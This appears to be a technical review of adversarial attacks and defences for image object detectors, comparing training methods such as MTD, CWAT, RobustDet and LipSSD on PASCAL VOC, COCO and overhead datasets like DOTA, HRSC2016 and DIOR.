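On PASCAL VOC, the class weighting did not help. Against a ten-step PGD attack on the classification loss, CWAT kept an AP50 of 22.4, compared with 22.9 for a version that limits each object's loss without weighting the classes. On COCO, whose images contain more objects and classes, CWAT kept 14.2, compared with 10.0 without class weights. The team's own implementation of MTD, the earlier method, kept 13.0 on COCO, 1.2 points less than CWAT.

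On VOC, limiting the losses had a larger effect than weighting the classes. In a simpler variant that limits the total classification and box losses, a limit of 6 raised AP50 under the classification attack from 17.3 to 21.8 but lowered clean AP50 from 46.9 to 43.0.

### Objectness in YOLO detectors

MTD and CWAT use only classification and box losses. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Choi and Tian (2022) attacked each of YOLOv4's three losses in turn. They used KITTI, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car, and a traffic-related subset of COCO. The table shows how many points of mAP (at an IoU of 0.5) the detector lost under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

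| Loss attacked | KITTI (80.1 clean) | COCO traffic subset (66.1 clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| Box | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Objectness | 55.8 | 47.1 |
| All three summed | 55.5 | 46.9 |

The classification attack had only a small effect on YOLOv4, while the same kind of attack reduced SSD's scores to almost zero. These scores are not comparable because the two detectors define classification loss differently. SSD treats background as one of its classes, so its classification loss covers both what an object is and whether an object is present. YOLOv4's classification loss counts only boxes that contain an object, and a separate objectness loss covers whether an object is present. A classification attack on YOLOv4 therefore tests much less than one on SSD.

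Choi and Tian also observed many false detections under the objectness attack. Most candidate boxes are on background, so an attacker can raise the objectness loss by making empty places look occupied. A high loss alone therefore does not show whether an attack creates false detections or hides real objects. An attacker who wants to hide a car tries to lower objectness on the car itself, as Du and colleagues did with their roof patches.

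Their defence extends MTD to three candidates. It takes one step on each of the three losses, keeps the image with the highest total loss and trains on it together with the unaltered image. Against the objectness attack at a budget of 4/255, this raised mAP on KITTI from 28.4 to 42.3. Training on objectness attacks alone did better, at 49.4, while MTD reached 36.1. On the COCO subset the methods scored about the same, with 34.8 for the three-candidate defence, 34.6 for training on attacks on the summed loss and 33.3 for training on objectness attacks alone.

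These results are good evidence for including objectness in the attack, but not for any particular way of choosing among the three losses. Choi and Tian suggest that objectness attacks work well because they lie between the other two kinds. Their evidence is a flattened plot of adversarial examples made from one image, and such plots can distort distances. They also do not report the defended detectors' accuracy on clean images, so it is unclear how much clean accuracy was lost for the 21-point gain on KITTI.

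### Separating clean and adversarial images

Two other methods are motivated by the drop in clean accuracy. In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) aimed to make detectors more accurate on clean images and more tolerant of natural corruptions such as noise, blur and snow. Their method, Det-AdvProp, uses adversarial examples as extra training data, with perturbations limited to only 1/255 in most experiments.

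Like MTD, Det-AdvProp compares a classification attack with a box attack and keeps the more damaging one. It then trains on both the clean and the altered image, but gives each its own batch normalization layers, which rescale features by their average and spread. Chen, Xie and colleagues reason that the two kinds of image have different feature statistics, so sharing these layers would harm accuracy on clean images. They discard the layers for adversarial images after training, so the extra layers don't slow the finished detector.

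Det-AdvProp raised the COCO mAP of EfficientDet-D3, a one-stage detector, from 46.8 to 47.6, averaged over the ten IoU thresholds. On corrupted versions of the same images, mAP rose from 28.8 to 30.8. Adversarial training with MTD at the same small budget lowered the clean score to 45.3 and raised the corrupted score to 29.9. Det-AdvProp takes about three times as long as ordinary training, but ordinary training for three times as long reached only 47.0 on clean images.

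These gains are useful for a drone that flies in haze or vibrates in the wind. The team tested only corruptions and a change of dataset, so the gains are not evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks. The experiments also give only weak evidence that gradient conflict matters in practice, because choosing the stronger attack beat attacking the summed loss by 0.5 points on clean images and 0.4 on corrupted ones.

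Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, took the separation further and applied it to deliberate attacks. They took an adversarially trained detector, trained it for a few more steps on clean images and measured its loss on adversarial ones, then did the reverse. The loss rose for most images in both cases. They concluded that the two kinds of image place conflicting demands on a detector with a single set of filters.

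Their detector, RobustDet, therefore has several sets of filters in each layer. A small additional network, the discriminator, examines the image and outputs M weights π_1 to π_M. The detector then combines its M sets of filters θ_i into the set it will use:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\,\theta_i$$

Training pushes the discriminator to give similar weights to images of the same kind and different weights to clean and adversarial images. The detector can then use different mixtures of filters for clean and adversarial images. An optional component trains the features to keep enough information to reconstruct the clean image.

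On PASCAL VOC, Dong and colleagues reported that RobustDet reached an AP50 of 75.4 on clean images, only 2.1 points below an ordinary SSD, and 41.5 under the classification attack. Adding the reconstruction part raised the score under attack to 45.9. MTD and CWAT had lost more than 20 points of clean AP50 and kept less than 30 under attack. RobustDet did better on both measures, but its protection depended on the discriminator recognising the attack.

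### The re-test on PASCAL VOC

Li and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of each defended detector, including any added parts. They used 20 PGD steps with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of a quarter of the budget. They had compared step sizes of one tenth, one quarter, one half and all of the budget, and one quarter gave the strongest attack. Earlier tests had used step sizes as large as the budget.

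They trained the MTD, CWAT and plain adversarial versions themselves, starting from detectors trained on clean images. For RobustDet, which they call AARD, they used the code and trained model its developers released. The table gives AP50. The class-weighted attack comes from CWAT.

| Training method | SSD, clean | SSD, classification attack | SSD, box attack | SSD, class-weighted attack | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, classification attack |
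|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Plain adversarial | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 | – | – |

Adversarial training raised SSD's score under attack from 1.3 points to about 20, but lowered its score on clean images by 21 to 22 points. The choice of attack loss made little difference. Under the classification attack on SSD, MTD, CWAT and plain adversarial training scored within 1.4 points of each other, close enough that another training run might change their order.

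The advantage of more than ten points that Zhang and Wang had found for MTD over the summed loss therefore disappeared. The re-test differed from the original in that Li and colleagues started from a trained detector, whereas Zhang and Wang trained from scratch. The formula that Li and colleagues give for MTD also takes the larger loss for each object, while the original method makes one choice per image. Even so, an advantage that disappears under a different training schedule and a stronger attack is a poor reason to prefer the more complicated method. Li and colleagues gained far more by changing the backbone's pretraining.

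RobustDet fell from the reported 41.5 to 0.7, slightly below a standard SSD, when only the attack's step size was changed and its budget stayed the same. Li and colleagues found that the discriminator recognised only large perturbations and that several small updates could bypass it.

The way PGD changes pixels helps explain how. If the attack starts from the unaltered image and the step equals the budget of 8, the first step moves a pixel of brightness 120 to 112 or 128. After each later step, the pixel can only be at 112, 120 or 128. Almost every pixel the attack changes therefore differs from the original by the full 8, and the discriminator learned to recognise images of this kind.

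With steps of 2, the same pixel can take nine values from 112 to 128. The first step uses only a quarter of the budget, and the discriminator may still classify the image as clean. The detector then keeps its clean filters, and the next gradient shows how to fool them. Because the gradient also passes through the discriminator, the attack can avoid changes that would activate the protective filters. Later steps can use the rest of the budget while the image is still classified as clean.

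Dong and colleagues tried several attacks, including PGD with 5, 10 and 20 steps and two attacks designed for detectors. Adding steps does not solve the problem if each step is too coarse. Tramèr and colleagues documented similar failures in defences for classifiers.

The original results for the other two methods were less misleading. Under the classification attack, MTD's score fell from 29.1 in the original paper to 19.6 in the re-test, while CWAT's fell only from 22.4 to 21.0. Different training may explain part of MTD's drop, but it can't explain RobustDet's, because the re-test used the original RobustDet model.

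### Missed objects and false detections

A drop in AP does not show what kind of mistake the detector is making. Zhang and Wang's pictures show wrong labels, missing boxes and boxes around objects that are not there, even at a budget of 2/255. To find out which mistakes lower AP the most, Li and colleagues broke down the errors of three adversarially trained detectors on COCO at a budget of 4/255: Faster R-CNN; FCOS, a one-stage model without anchors; and DN-DETR, a detection transformer.

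Their analysis tool removes each type of error in turn and records how much the score recovers. For all three detectors, the classification attack mainly caused missed objects and confusion between objects and background. Confusion between types of object mattered less. This fits the YOLOv4 results, where deciding whether a box contained anything was also the weakest point. If an analyst were counting vehicles in a car park, such an attack would affect the count more than the labels on the vehicles still detected.

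AP50 gives little weight to errors in box position. On COCO, the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN had a clean AP50 of 49.3, which fell to 40.5 under a box attack and 25.5 under a classification attack. At a stricter IoU threshold of 0.75, the two attacks did nearly equal damage, lowering the clean score of 31.6 to 17.0 and 15.1 respectively. FCOS and DN-DETR held up better against the box attack, scoring 28.0 and 25.0 at the stricter threshold.

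A ranking by AP50 alone can therefore hide inaccurate boxes. This may not matter for applications that only count objects, but it matters more if software uses the box to measure a ship's length or point a second camera.

### Robust detector training in 2025 and 2026

The methods in the re-test are now several years old, and recent work has moved away from adjusting the attack loss. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, limit how strongly the detector can react to any small change in the image. Their approach uses the Lipschitz constant L of a network g, a number that satisfies

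$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every image x and every change δ. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squares. If L is 1, the output can never move further than the input did. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of the constants of its layers, so a designer can control it one layer at a time.

Lébé and colleagues rebuilt most of the layers in SSD's backbone and classification head to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. They also made the filters orthogonal to keep the training signal from fading between layers. A single setting in the classification loss adjusts the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. They left the box head unconstrained because researchers do not yet know how well such networks can learn regression.

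The constraint works without adversarial examples, but it can also be combined with adversarial training. On PASCAL VOC, an adversarially trained LipSSD scored up to 15 points of AP50 more than an adversarially trained SSD on attacks that neither had seen in training. The tests were demanding because the attacker had full knowledge of the model and used 40 steps for PGD and 50 to 100 for other attacks. However, the method does not guarantee correct detections, because the bound does not cover box regression or NMS.

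These scores are not comparable with those of the re-test, because LipSSD's budget limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. Lébé and colleagues illustrate their method with a budget of 2, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker who spreads this budget evenly over a colour image of 300 by 300 pixels can change every value by about one brightness level out of 255, but one who concentrates it on a car of 20 by 10 pixels can change each value there by about 21 levels. This kind of budget therefore allows much larger changes to small objects than a per-pixel limit of 8/255 does.

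LipSSD's orthogonal filters prevent it from starting with the weights of an ordinary pre-trained backbone, so it cannot directly use the robust backbones that helped most in Li and colleagues' work. The design also excludes detection transformers for now, because no one has found a satisfactory way to bound their attention layers.

*AdROD* (2026), on detectors for self-driving cars, illustrates another limit of adversarial training, which is that protection can weaken when an attack differs from the training examples. Two of the detectors it compares had trained on solid patterns confined to one region, but the test used semi-transparent patterns over the whole image. The detector trained on attacks against stop signs, the class attacked in the test, did noticeably better than the one trained on attacks against people. Protection weakened even though the test was simple, with digitally applied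 patterns and only one attacked object per frame. *PBCAT* (2025) addresses the same problem by including patches in the training.

### Applying the results to overhead images

Some of these findings depend very little on the camera's position. Overhead detectors also have a shared backbone and a loss with several terms, so an attacker can choose which output to damage. RobustDet's flaw was in how it recognised an attack, and there is no reason to expect that attacks that use small steps would stop working on satellite images. Anyone who proposes a similar switch for aerial images should test it with small steps and with gradients that pass through the switch.

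The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to overhead imagery. The PASCAL VOC training set has 40,058 objects in 16,551 images, or about 2.4 per image. DOTA-v1.0 averages 67, although its images are also much larger. Shrinking a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel tile to SSD's usual 300 by 300 would reduce a 45-pixel car to 13 pixels. Zhang and Wang list small objects among their robust detector's failure cases, so on overhead scenes it may lose more than 21 points on clean images and keep fewer than 20 under attack.

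CWAT, by contrast, could help more on overhead imagery than on ordinary photographs. Its class weights made no difference on VOC, where a typical photograph has few objects, but helped somewhat on the busier images of COCO. Overhead tiles can be far more crowded than either, with a more uneven mix of classes. A fair test would compare CWAT with plain adversarial training on tiles that mix many cars with a few aircraft or ships, and report the score for each class.

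Oriented detectors include the rotation angle in the box loss, which adds another gradient that may align or conflict with the others. None of the experiments on photographs includes this angle.

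## From robust classifiers to robust detectors

The adversarially trained detectors in the re-test learned from 16,551 photographs, whereas ImageNet, the usual dataset for pretraining backbones, has 1.28 million training images. Adversarial training needs a lot of data, so a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet might give a detector robustness that it could not learn from a small set of labelled boxes. On ordinary photographs, much of the backbone's robustness carries over to detection. Whether this holds for overhead images is still an open question, because most work on robust classifiers for them classifies whole tiles rather than detecting objects with boxes.

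### Starting from a robust backbone

Li and colleagues built a detector around a ResNet-50 backbone that another team had adversarially trained on ImageNet, then adversarially trained the whole detector on images with labelled boxes. They used a tenth of the usual learning rate for the backbone, to preserve its robustness while the new head learned at the normal rate.

To avoid the cost of separate PGD steps, Li and colleagues used a procedure called FreeAT, which reuses gradients in the same way as CWAT:

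1. Add the current perturbation δ to a batch of images.
2. Run one backward pass, which gives the gradient of the detection loss for both the pixels and the detector's parameters.
3. Update the parameters.
4. Move each value of δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it to the budget.
5. Use the same batch again until it has had m passes, then carry δ over to the next batch.

With m = 4, a 24-epoch schedule goes through the dataset six times and uses each batch four times. The number of updates, and so the amount of computation, is close to that of ordinary training. On PASCAL VOC with a budget of 8/255, a Faster R-CNN trained this way reached an AP50 of 69.7 on clean images and 32.2 under the classification attack. Training with ten PGD steps gave 68.9 and 32.4.

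The number of passes, m, affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. With m = 2, the detector scored 75.7 on clean images but only 25.7 under attack. Half of its updates used a perturbation left over from other images, which is a weak attack. With m = 6, it scored 64.7 and 31.1, perhaps because it went through the dataset only four times.

FreeAT moves pixels by the full budget at each step, but detectors trained with it also withstood the smaller steps of the test attack, unlike RobustDet.

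### Which part of the recipe matters

The table shows AP50 on PASCAL VOC for adversarially trained Faster R-CNN models. SGD and AdamW are optimisers, which turn gradients into parameter updates. AdamW adapts the step size to each parameter.

| Starting backbone | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Classification attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | AdamW | full | 48.4 | 18.3 |
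| From an ordinary VOC detector | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| From an ordinary VOC detector | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust ImageNet | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Robust ImageNet | SGD | one tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| Robust ImageNet | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust ImageNet | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Robust ImageNet | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

The full recipe raised the score under attack from 19.0 to 32.2 and the clean score from 58.5 to 69.7. Changing only the starting backbone, with SGD at the full learning rate, accounts for 10.0 of the 13.2 points gained under attack. The lower learning rate adds 2.1 points and AdamW another 1.1. The ordinary detector's clean score is 80.4, so adversarial training lowered the clean score by about 11 points with the full recipe, compared with 22 before.

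A robust backbone helps little unless the learning rate for fine-tuning is low enough. With AdamW at the full learning rate, the detector scored 21.2 under attack with the robust backbone and 20.0 with an ordinary detector's backbone, apparently because fine-tuning had erased nearly all of the robust backbone's advantage. Rates from a hundredth to a tenth of the normal value all worked well, but at a fifth the clean score fell to 63.4 and the attacked score to 28.5. Anyone who applies the recipe to another dataset should therefore check the learning rate again.

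Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning can destroy robustness. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares 231 classification models and seven ways of fine-tuning them, and describes how models gain accuracy on a new task by learning features that are easy to attack. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Yamada and Otani, 2022) stud​ied image corruptions instead of attacks, and found that classifiers made robust on ImageNet lost that robustness when all their layers were fine-tuned on CIFAR10.

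Longer training did not make up for the lack of a robust backbone. When Li and colleagues trained detectors with ordinary backbones for up to ten times as long, the detectors' robustness levelled off well below the recipe's. Doubling the recipe's training schedule changed its scores to 70.1 on clean images and 31.2 under attack. They call this a modest gain, but only the clean score improved.

The choice of attack loss still made little difference. With the robust backbone, MTD, CWAT and plain adversarial training scored between 30.8 and 32.2 on Faster R-CNN. The backbone produced a smaller gain on SSD, where the score for plain adversarial training rose from 20.7 to 25.2. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gain on Faster R-CNN to its higher input resolution (1,000 by 600 pixels, compared with 300 by 300), but the two detectors also differ in other ways.

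### Better backbones on COCO

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on COCO with a budget of 4/255. They also tried ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional backbone with about as many parameters as ResNet-50. The table gives AP50 for adversarially trained detectors, first on clean images and then under the classification attack.

| Detector | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust ConvNeXt-T |
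|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

The robust ResNet-50 added 7 to 9 points under attack, and ConvNeXt-T added a further 4 to 7. The benefit was less consistent against attacks on the bounding boxes, where the robust ResNet-50 raised FCOS from 33.9 to 44.4 but DN-DETR only from 43.6 to 43.8.

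ConvNeXt-T is also the more robust classifier. It kept 48.8% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, compared with 36.4% for the ResNet-50. However, its design is newer, so its advantage in detection may not come from robust pretraining alone. A fairer comparison uses two ConvNeXt-T backbones, trained by other teams, that differ only in their adversarial training. Their ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.4% and 48.8%, and detectors using the more robust backbone scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher in AP50 under attack. This is good evidence that better robust pretraining helps detection, though two backbones are too few to predict how much further improvement would help.

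Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet takes three to four times as long as ordinary pretraining, but several teams have publicly released robust backbones. The choice is still limited. *PBCAT*, which starts from the same robust ResNet-50, does not cover YOLO detectors because no robust backbone was available for them. This is an obstacle for overhead detection, where YOLO models are common.

### Why the head still needs training

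A classifier has no layers for proposing or adjusting boxes, so a detector's head has to learn these tasks from detection images. In the frozen-backbone row of the first table, fine-tuning on adversarial examples updated only the layers after the backbone, and the detector still reached 30.0 under attack. Li and colleagues did not combine a robust backbone with a head trained only on clean images, so their results do not show how much of the protection depends on adversarially training the head.

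How the detection head is trained may matter, because robust pretraining reduces how much the features change under attack but doesn't eliminate the change. A head trained only on clean images may be very sensitive to the remaining changes, and a small shift can push an objectness score below the cut-off or move a box.

Later layers can't compensate much for fragile early ones. Li and colleagues split a ResNet-50 classifier into two halves with about the same number of parameters and adversarially trained one half while freezing the other. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the classifier kept 38.6% accuracy under attack when they trained the early half and 9.9% when they trained the later half. They suggest that a perturbation grows as it passes through the network, so it is best to suppress it early. The experiment supports starting with a robust backbone, but both halves belonged to a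 classifier, so it provides little evidence about a detection head.

The three detectors have very different heads, but under attack on COCO they scored within 2.5 points of each other with the robust ResNet-50 and within 0.7 with ConvNeXt-T. Li and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more than the head for robustness, and they later shifted computation from the head to the backbone. Their conclusion applies only to the design of the head, since all three heads had been trained on adversarial examples, and it does not mean that this training is unnecessary.

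Smaller differences between backbones can disappear in detection. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared an ordinary classifier with seven backbones that had learned from unlabelled images. On ImageNet, attacks cut the ordinary backbone's accuracy by 55% and that of the best alternative, MoCoV3, by 46%. When the researchers froze the backbones and trained a Faster R-CNN on each to find people, attacks cut the mAP of both by 79%. They suggest that the rest of the detector may override the backbone's properties. The result does not contradict the gains on COCO, because none of these backbones had trained on adversarial examples and the attacks on the detectors were of another type. But it shows that a classifier's robustness score does not reliably predict the robustness of a detector built on it.

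### Robust labels for overhead tiles

Scene classification assigns one label, such as "harbour" or "dense residential", to a whole overhead tile. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, a 2022 review, found that most research on adversarial attacks in remote sensing concerned this task. The two main datasets are UC Merced, which has 2,100 tiles of 256 by 256 pixels in 21 classes at 0.3 metres per pixel, and AID, which has 10,000 tiles of 600 by 600 pixels in 30 classes at 0.5 to 8 metres per pixel.

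Undefended classifiers on both datasets are easy to fool. Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, computed adversarial tiles on a ResNet18 and used them to attack 16 networks. Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, used public ImageNet backbones and ImageNet photographs to find perturbations, within a budget of 16/255, that strongly activate a small group of units in the network. They needed neither the target classifier nor any overhead images. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean tiles, then under attack.

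| Attack | Classifier | UC Merced | AID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Ghamisi, white-box | ResNet18 | 95.9 / 3.0 | 94.8 / 0.02 |
| Xu and Ghamisi, transfer | ResNet50 | 96.8 / 25.5 | 92.7 / 6.2 |
| Bai and colleagues, from the public backbone | ResNet50 | 94.5 / 14.4 | 90.4 / 6.8 |

The attack by Bai and colleagues worked well because their classifiers kept most of the public backbone's layers unchanged. When they computed the perturbation on a public ResNet18 instead, the ResNet50 classifier kept 39.0% accuracy on UC Merced. The detection recipe may have the same weakness, because its low learning rate keeps the backbone close to a version that an attacker can download. A robust backbone should be harder to exploit this way, but Bai and colleagues attacked only ordinary ones.

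Xu, Du and Zhang (2021) found in *Assessing the Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* that adversarial training also made scene classifiers much more resistant on three overhead datasets. According to the 2022 review, however, they tested it only against FGSM, a single-step attack. RobustDet's collapse under small steps is a reason to be cautious about such a result.

The standard for a convincing test has since risen. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, attacked a wide range of AID classifiers with AutoAttack, and even the best was less than 0.05% accurate. They also tested detectors on DOTA, but mainly against adversarial patches. Because the two parts of their benchmark use different images and attacks, they cannot show whether a robust classifier makes a robust detector.

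Small datasets are another difficulty. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction-Assisted and Distance-Optimized Adversarial Training*, argue that scarce labels make overhead scene classifiers overfit, which may leave them more vulnerable to attack. ImageNet has about 600 times as many training images as UC Merced has tiles, so a backbone adversarially trained on UC Merced alone would lack the large training set that is the main advantage of the ImageNet recipe.

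Some defences would not make a detector more robust when it reuses the classifier's backbone. *Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) describes a method that removes the perturbation from a tile before classification. It reports better robustness on UC Merced and AID, but the protection comes from the cleaning step, not the backbone. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (March 2026) still lists robustness to attacks as an open challenge for the task.

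It is still unclear whether a detector built on a foundation model would resist attack. Foundation models are large networks that developers train on broad collections of data and then adapt to many tasks. *REOBench* (2025) describes itself as the first study of robustness in foundation models for remote sensing. *GeoThreat* (2026) describes attacks on large models that interpret overhead images in words. These attacks transfer between models and push them towards an answer the attacker has chosen.

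### Why a robust label need not give a robust box

A ResNet-50 classifier reduces a UC Merced tile to an 8 by 8 grid of cells and computes the label from their average. If an attack raises a feature by one unit in half of the cells and lowers it by one unit in the other half, the average and the label stay the same. Training the classifier to resist attacks that change the label does not penalise such a change. A detector uses each cell separately, so the same change could hide a car in one place and create a false one in another.

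Most of a tile is irrelevant to detecting any one object. At 0.3 metres per pixel, a car covers about 90 of the tile's 65,536 pixels, or 0.14%. A classifier can recognise a forest or a car park from texture and layout across the whole tile, without finding a single tree or car. Its label also doesn't depend on exact positions, but a detector's small box can go from a hit to a miss if it shifts by a few pixels.

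Scene classifiers have no background class, because every tile in these datasets belongs to one of the listed scenes. A detector must reject thousands of candidate boxes on empty ground. Missed objects and confusion with the background were the main errors of robust detectors under attack, and training on tile labels does not directly address these errors.

These arguments are incomplete, because they also apply to ImageNet classifiers, which average over the image and have no background class but whose robustness still carried over to detection. One likely difference is that the labelled object usually fills much of an ImageNet photograph, so the features that support the label also describe the object. The same is true of some overhead classes, such as "airplane" and "storage tanks", and a backbone trained on them might transfer better than one trained on forests and beaches. Li and colleagues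 also fine-tuned their detectors on adversarial examples labelled with boxes, which could correct part of the mismatch.

Experiments on other overhead tasks support the concern that labels and positions fail differently. Xu and Ghamisi compared two ways of computing a transfer attack. One imitates an average of ten images, and the other imitates strips cut from ten images and stitched together. In one test on AID, they fooled the target classifier on 77.0% and 76.5% of tiles, respectively. Against a network that labels every pixel, the averaged version caused errors on 71.6% of pixels in aerial images of Vaihingen, a German town, and the stitched version on 44.3%. The gap was smaller on satellite images of Zurich, at 52.4% and 45.2%. Xu and Ghamisi suggest that the stitched pattern mainly disturbs the arrangement of the scene, which matters more for a single label than for individual pixels.

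*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) studies networks that compare two images of the same place and report what has changed. Attacks could make the networks badly wrong about the type of change while they still located the changed areas fairly well. Yu and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the whole path from image to prediction, not just the backbone family.

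No published study appears to have used a robust overhead scene classifier as the backbone of a detector and measured the detector's performance under attack. The closest work, *A Class Activation Mapping Guided Adversarial Training Method for Land-Use Classification* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), applied one training method to both land-use classification and object detection. This does not test whether a classifier's robustness carries over to a detector.

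Existing scores cannot fill this gap because classification accuracy and AP measure different things. Accuracy is the share of tiles labeled correctly, and random guessing gives about 5% on UC Merced. AP also depends on how well a detector finds, places and ranks its boxes, and it has no comparable baseline for guessing. The robust ResNet-50 kept 36.4% accuracy on ImageNet and gave Faster R-CNN an AP50 of 25.5 on COCO, but the 11-point difference does not measure robustness lost in moving from classification to detection.

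A direct test would be to train the same detector on DOTA from three versions of one backbone: an ordinary ImageNet version, a robust ImageNet version and one adversarially trained on overhead scenes. If all three received the same adversarial fine-tuning and faced the same attack, any difference in AP would come from the pretraining. Repeating each run with a head trained only on clean images would show how much protection the backbone provides by itself.

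## Training experiments on aerial and satellite datasets

No one appears to have run that comparison of three backbones, but a few teams have used adversarial examples to train detectors on overhead images. Published results show modest gains against whole-image perturbations. On satellite images of ships, the best-documented defence has an mAP of about 83 without an attack and 15 to 19 under attack.

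### Filters that adapt to the image

*Learning Adversarially Robust Object Detector with Consistency Regularization in Remote Sensing Images* (2023) describes that defence, an SSD detector with a VGG16 backbone. It takes two ideas from RobustDet: filters that change with the input, and a component that reconstructs the clean image from the detector's features.

A measurement by Dong and colleagues, who developed RobustDet, gives a reason for using such filters. They compared the training gradient from clean images, g₁, with the one from adversarial images, g₂:

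$$R = \frac{g_1^{\top} g_2}{|g_2|^2}$$

A value near zero means that learning from one kind of image hardly affects the detector's performance on the other, and a negative value means that it makes performance on the other worse. Dong and colleagues found some negative values in the first few layers of an adversarially trained SSD. The 2023 detector therefore uses adaptive filters in the layers before the first one that feeds the detection head.

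RobustDet mixes several sets of filters and gives each set a single weight. The newer design, multi-dimensional adversarial convolution (MAConv), also weights the parts of each filter. In every layer that uses it, MAConv works as follows:

1. Average each input channel over the whole feature map, which leaves one number per channel.
2. Pass these numbers through a small fully connected layer.
3. Use four parallel branches to compute weights between 0 and 1 for the sets of filters, the input channels, the output channels and the positions in the filter window.
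4. Multiply the filters by these weights, add the sets together and apply the result to the layer's input.

For input x and n sets of filters k_1 to k_n, the output is

$$y = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_{ki}\odot\pi_{ni}\odot\pi_{oi}\odot\pi_{si}\odot k_i\Big) * x$$

where the four π terms are the weights from step 3, in the same order. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication along the matching dimension, and the asterisk means convolution. In a layer with 64 input channels, 128 output channels and filters of 3 by 3 pixels, MAConv computes 201 weights (64 + 128 + 9) in addition to those for the sets.

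The second part of the defence is a consistency loss. A decoder reconstructs the clean image from the features, and the loss penalises the detector if its class predictions for the reconstruction, q, differ from those for the original clean image, p. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cr} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,KL(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,KL(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

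Here KL(p‖m) is the sum of p log(p/m) over the classes. If the detector gives a ship a probability of 0.9 in the clean image and 0.5 in the reconstruction, with the rest going to background, the divergence is about 0.10. It would be 0 if the predictions were identical, and it cannot exceed 0.69.

Training minimises the detection loss on clean and adversarial images, plus 0.16 times the squared pixel error of the reconstruction and 5 times the consistency loss. As in MTD, the adversarial image is the candidate that raises the loss the most.

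### Results on HRSC2016, UCAS-AOD and DIOR

The MAConv team trained detectors on 436 images from HRSC2016, 1,110 from UCAS-AOD and 11,725 from DIOR. They attacked the detectors with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, with the class-weighted attack from CWAT, and with 150 steps of DAG, an older attack that tries to give every candidate box a wrong class. The table gives mAP on the HRSC2016 test set at an IoU of 0.5. The last column shows RobustDet's scores plus the gains the team reported.

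| Attack | RobustDet | Gain | MAConv detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.98 | 2.29 | 83.27 |
| PGD, classification loss | 10.85 | 4.57 | 15.42 |
| PGD, box loss | 11.57 | 4.99 | 16.56 |
| Class-weighted | 11.12 | 4.53 | 15.65 |
| DAG | 13.54 | 5.93 | 19.47 |

The new detector beats RobustDet in every row, but the classification attack still removes 68 of its 83 points. RobustDet's scores are surprisingly low, given that Dong and colleagues reported 41.5 under a classification attack on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, while HRSC2016 has only one. Part of the reason may be that the VOC training set has 38 times as many images. *ARMOR* also describes scarce data as an obstacle to adversarial training on aerial images.

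The new detector's advantage over RobustDet was smaller on the other datasets. On UCAS-AOD, it was at most 4.34 points under attack. An undefended SSD fell to 1.36 on that dataset, and scores were lower for cars than for aircraft. On DIOR, the largest and most varied of the three datasets, the advantage was 2.28 points on clean images but only 1.32 to 1.61 points under attack.

The team also ranks its detector above MTD and CWAT, and notes that these two methods lose accuracy on clean images. The comparison has to consider accuracy both on clean images and under attack. In the VOC re-test by Li and colleagues, adversarially trained SSD models scored about 55 on clean images and 20 under attack. The MAConv detector, by contrast, loses almost no accuracy on clean images but scores low under attack. A user who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer it, but it gives much less protection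 than the term "robust detector" suggests.

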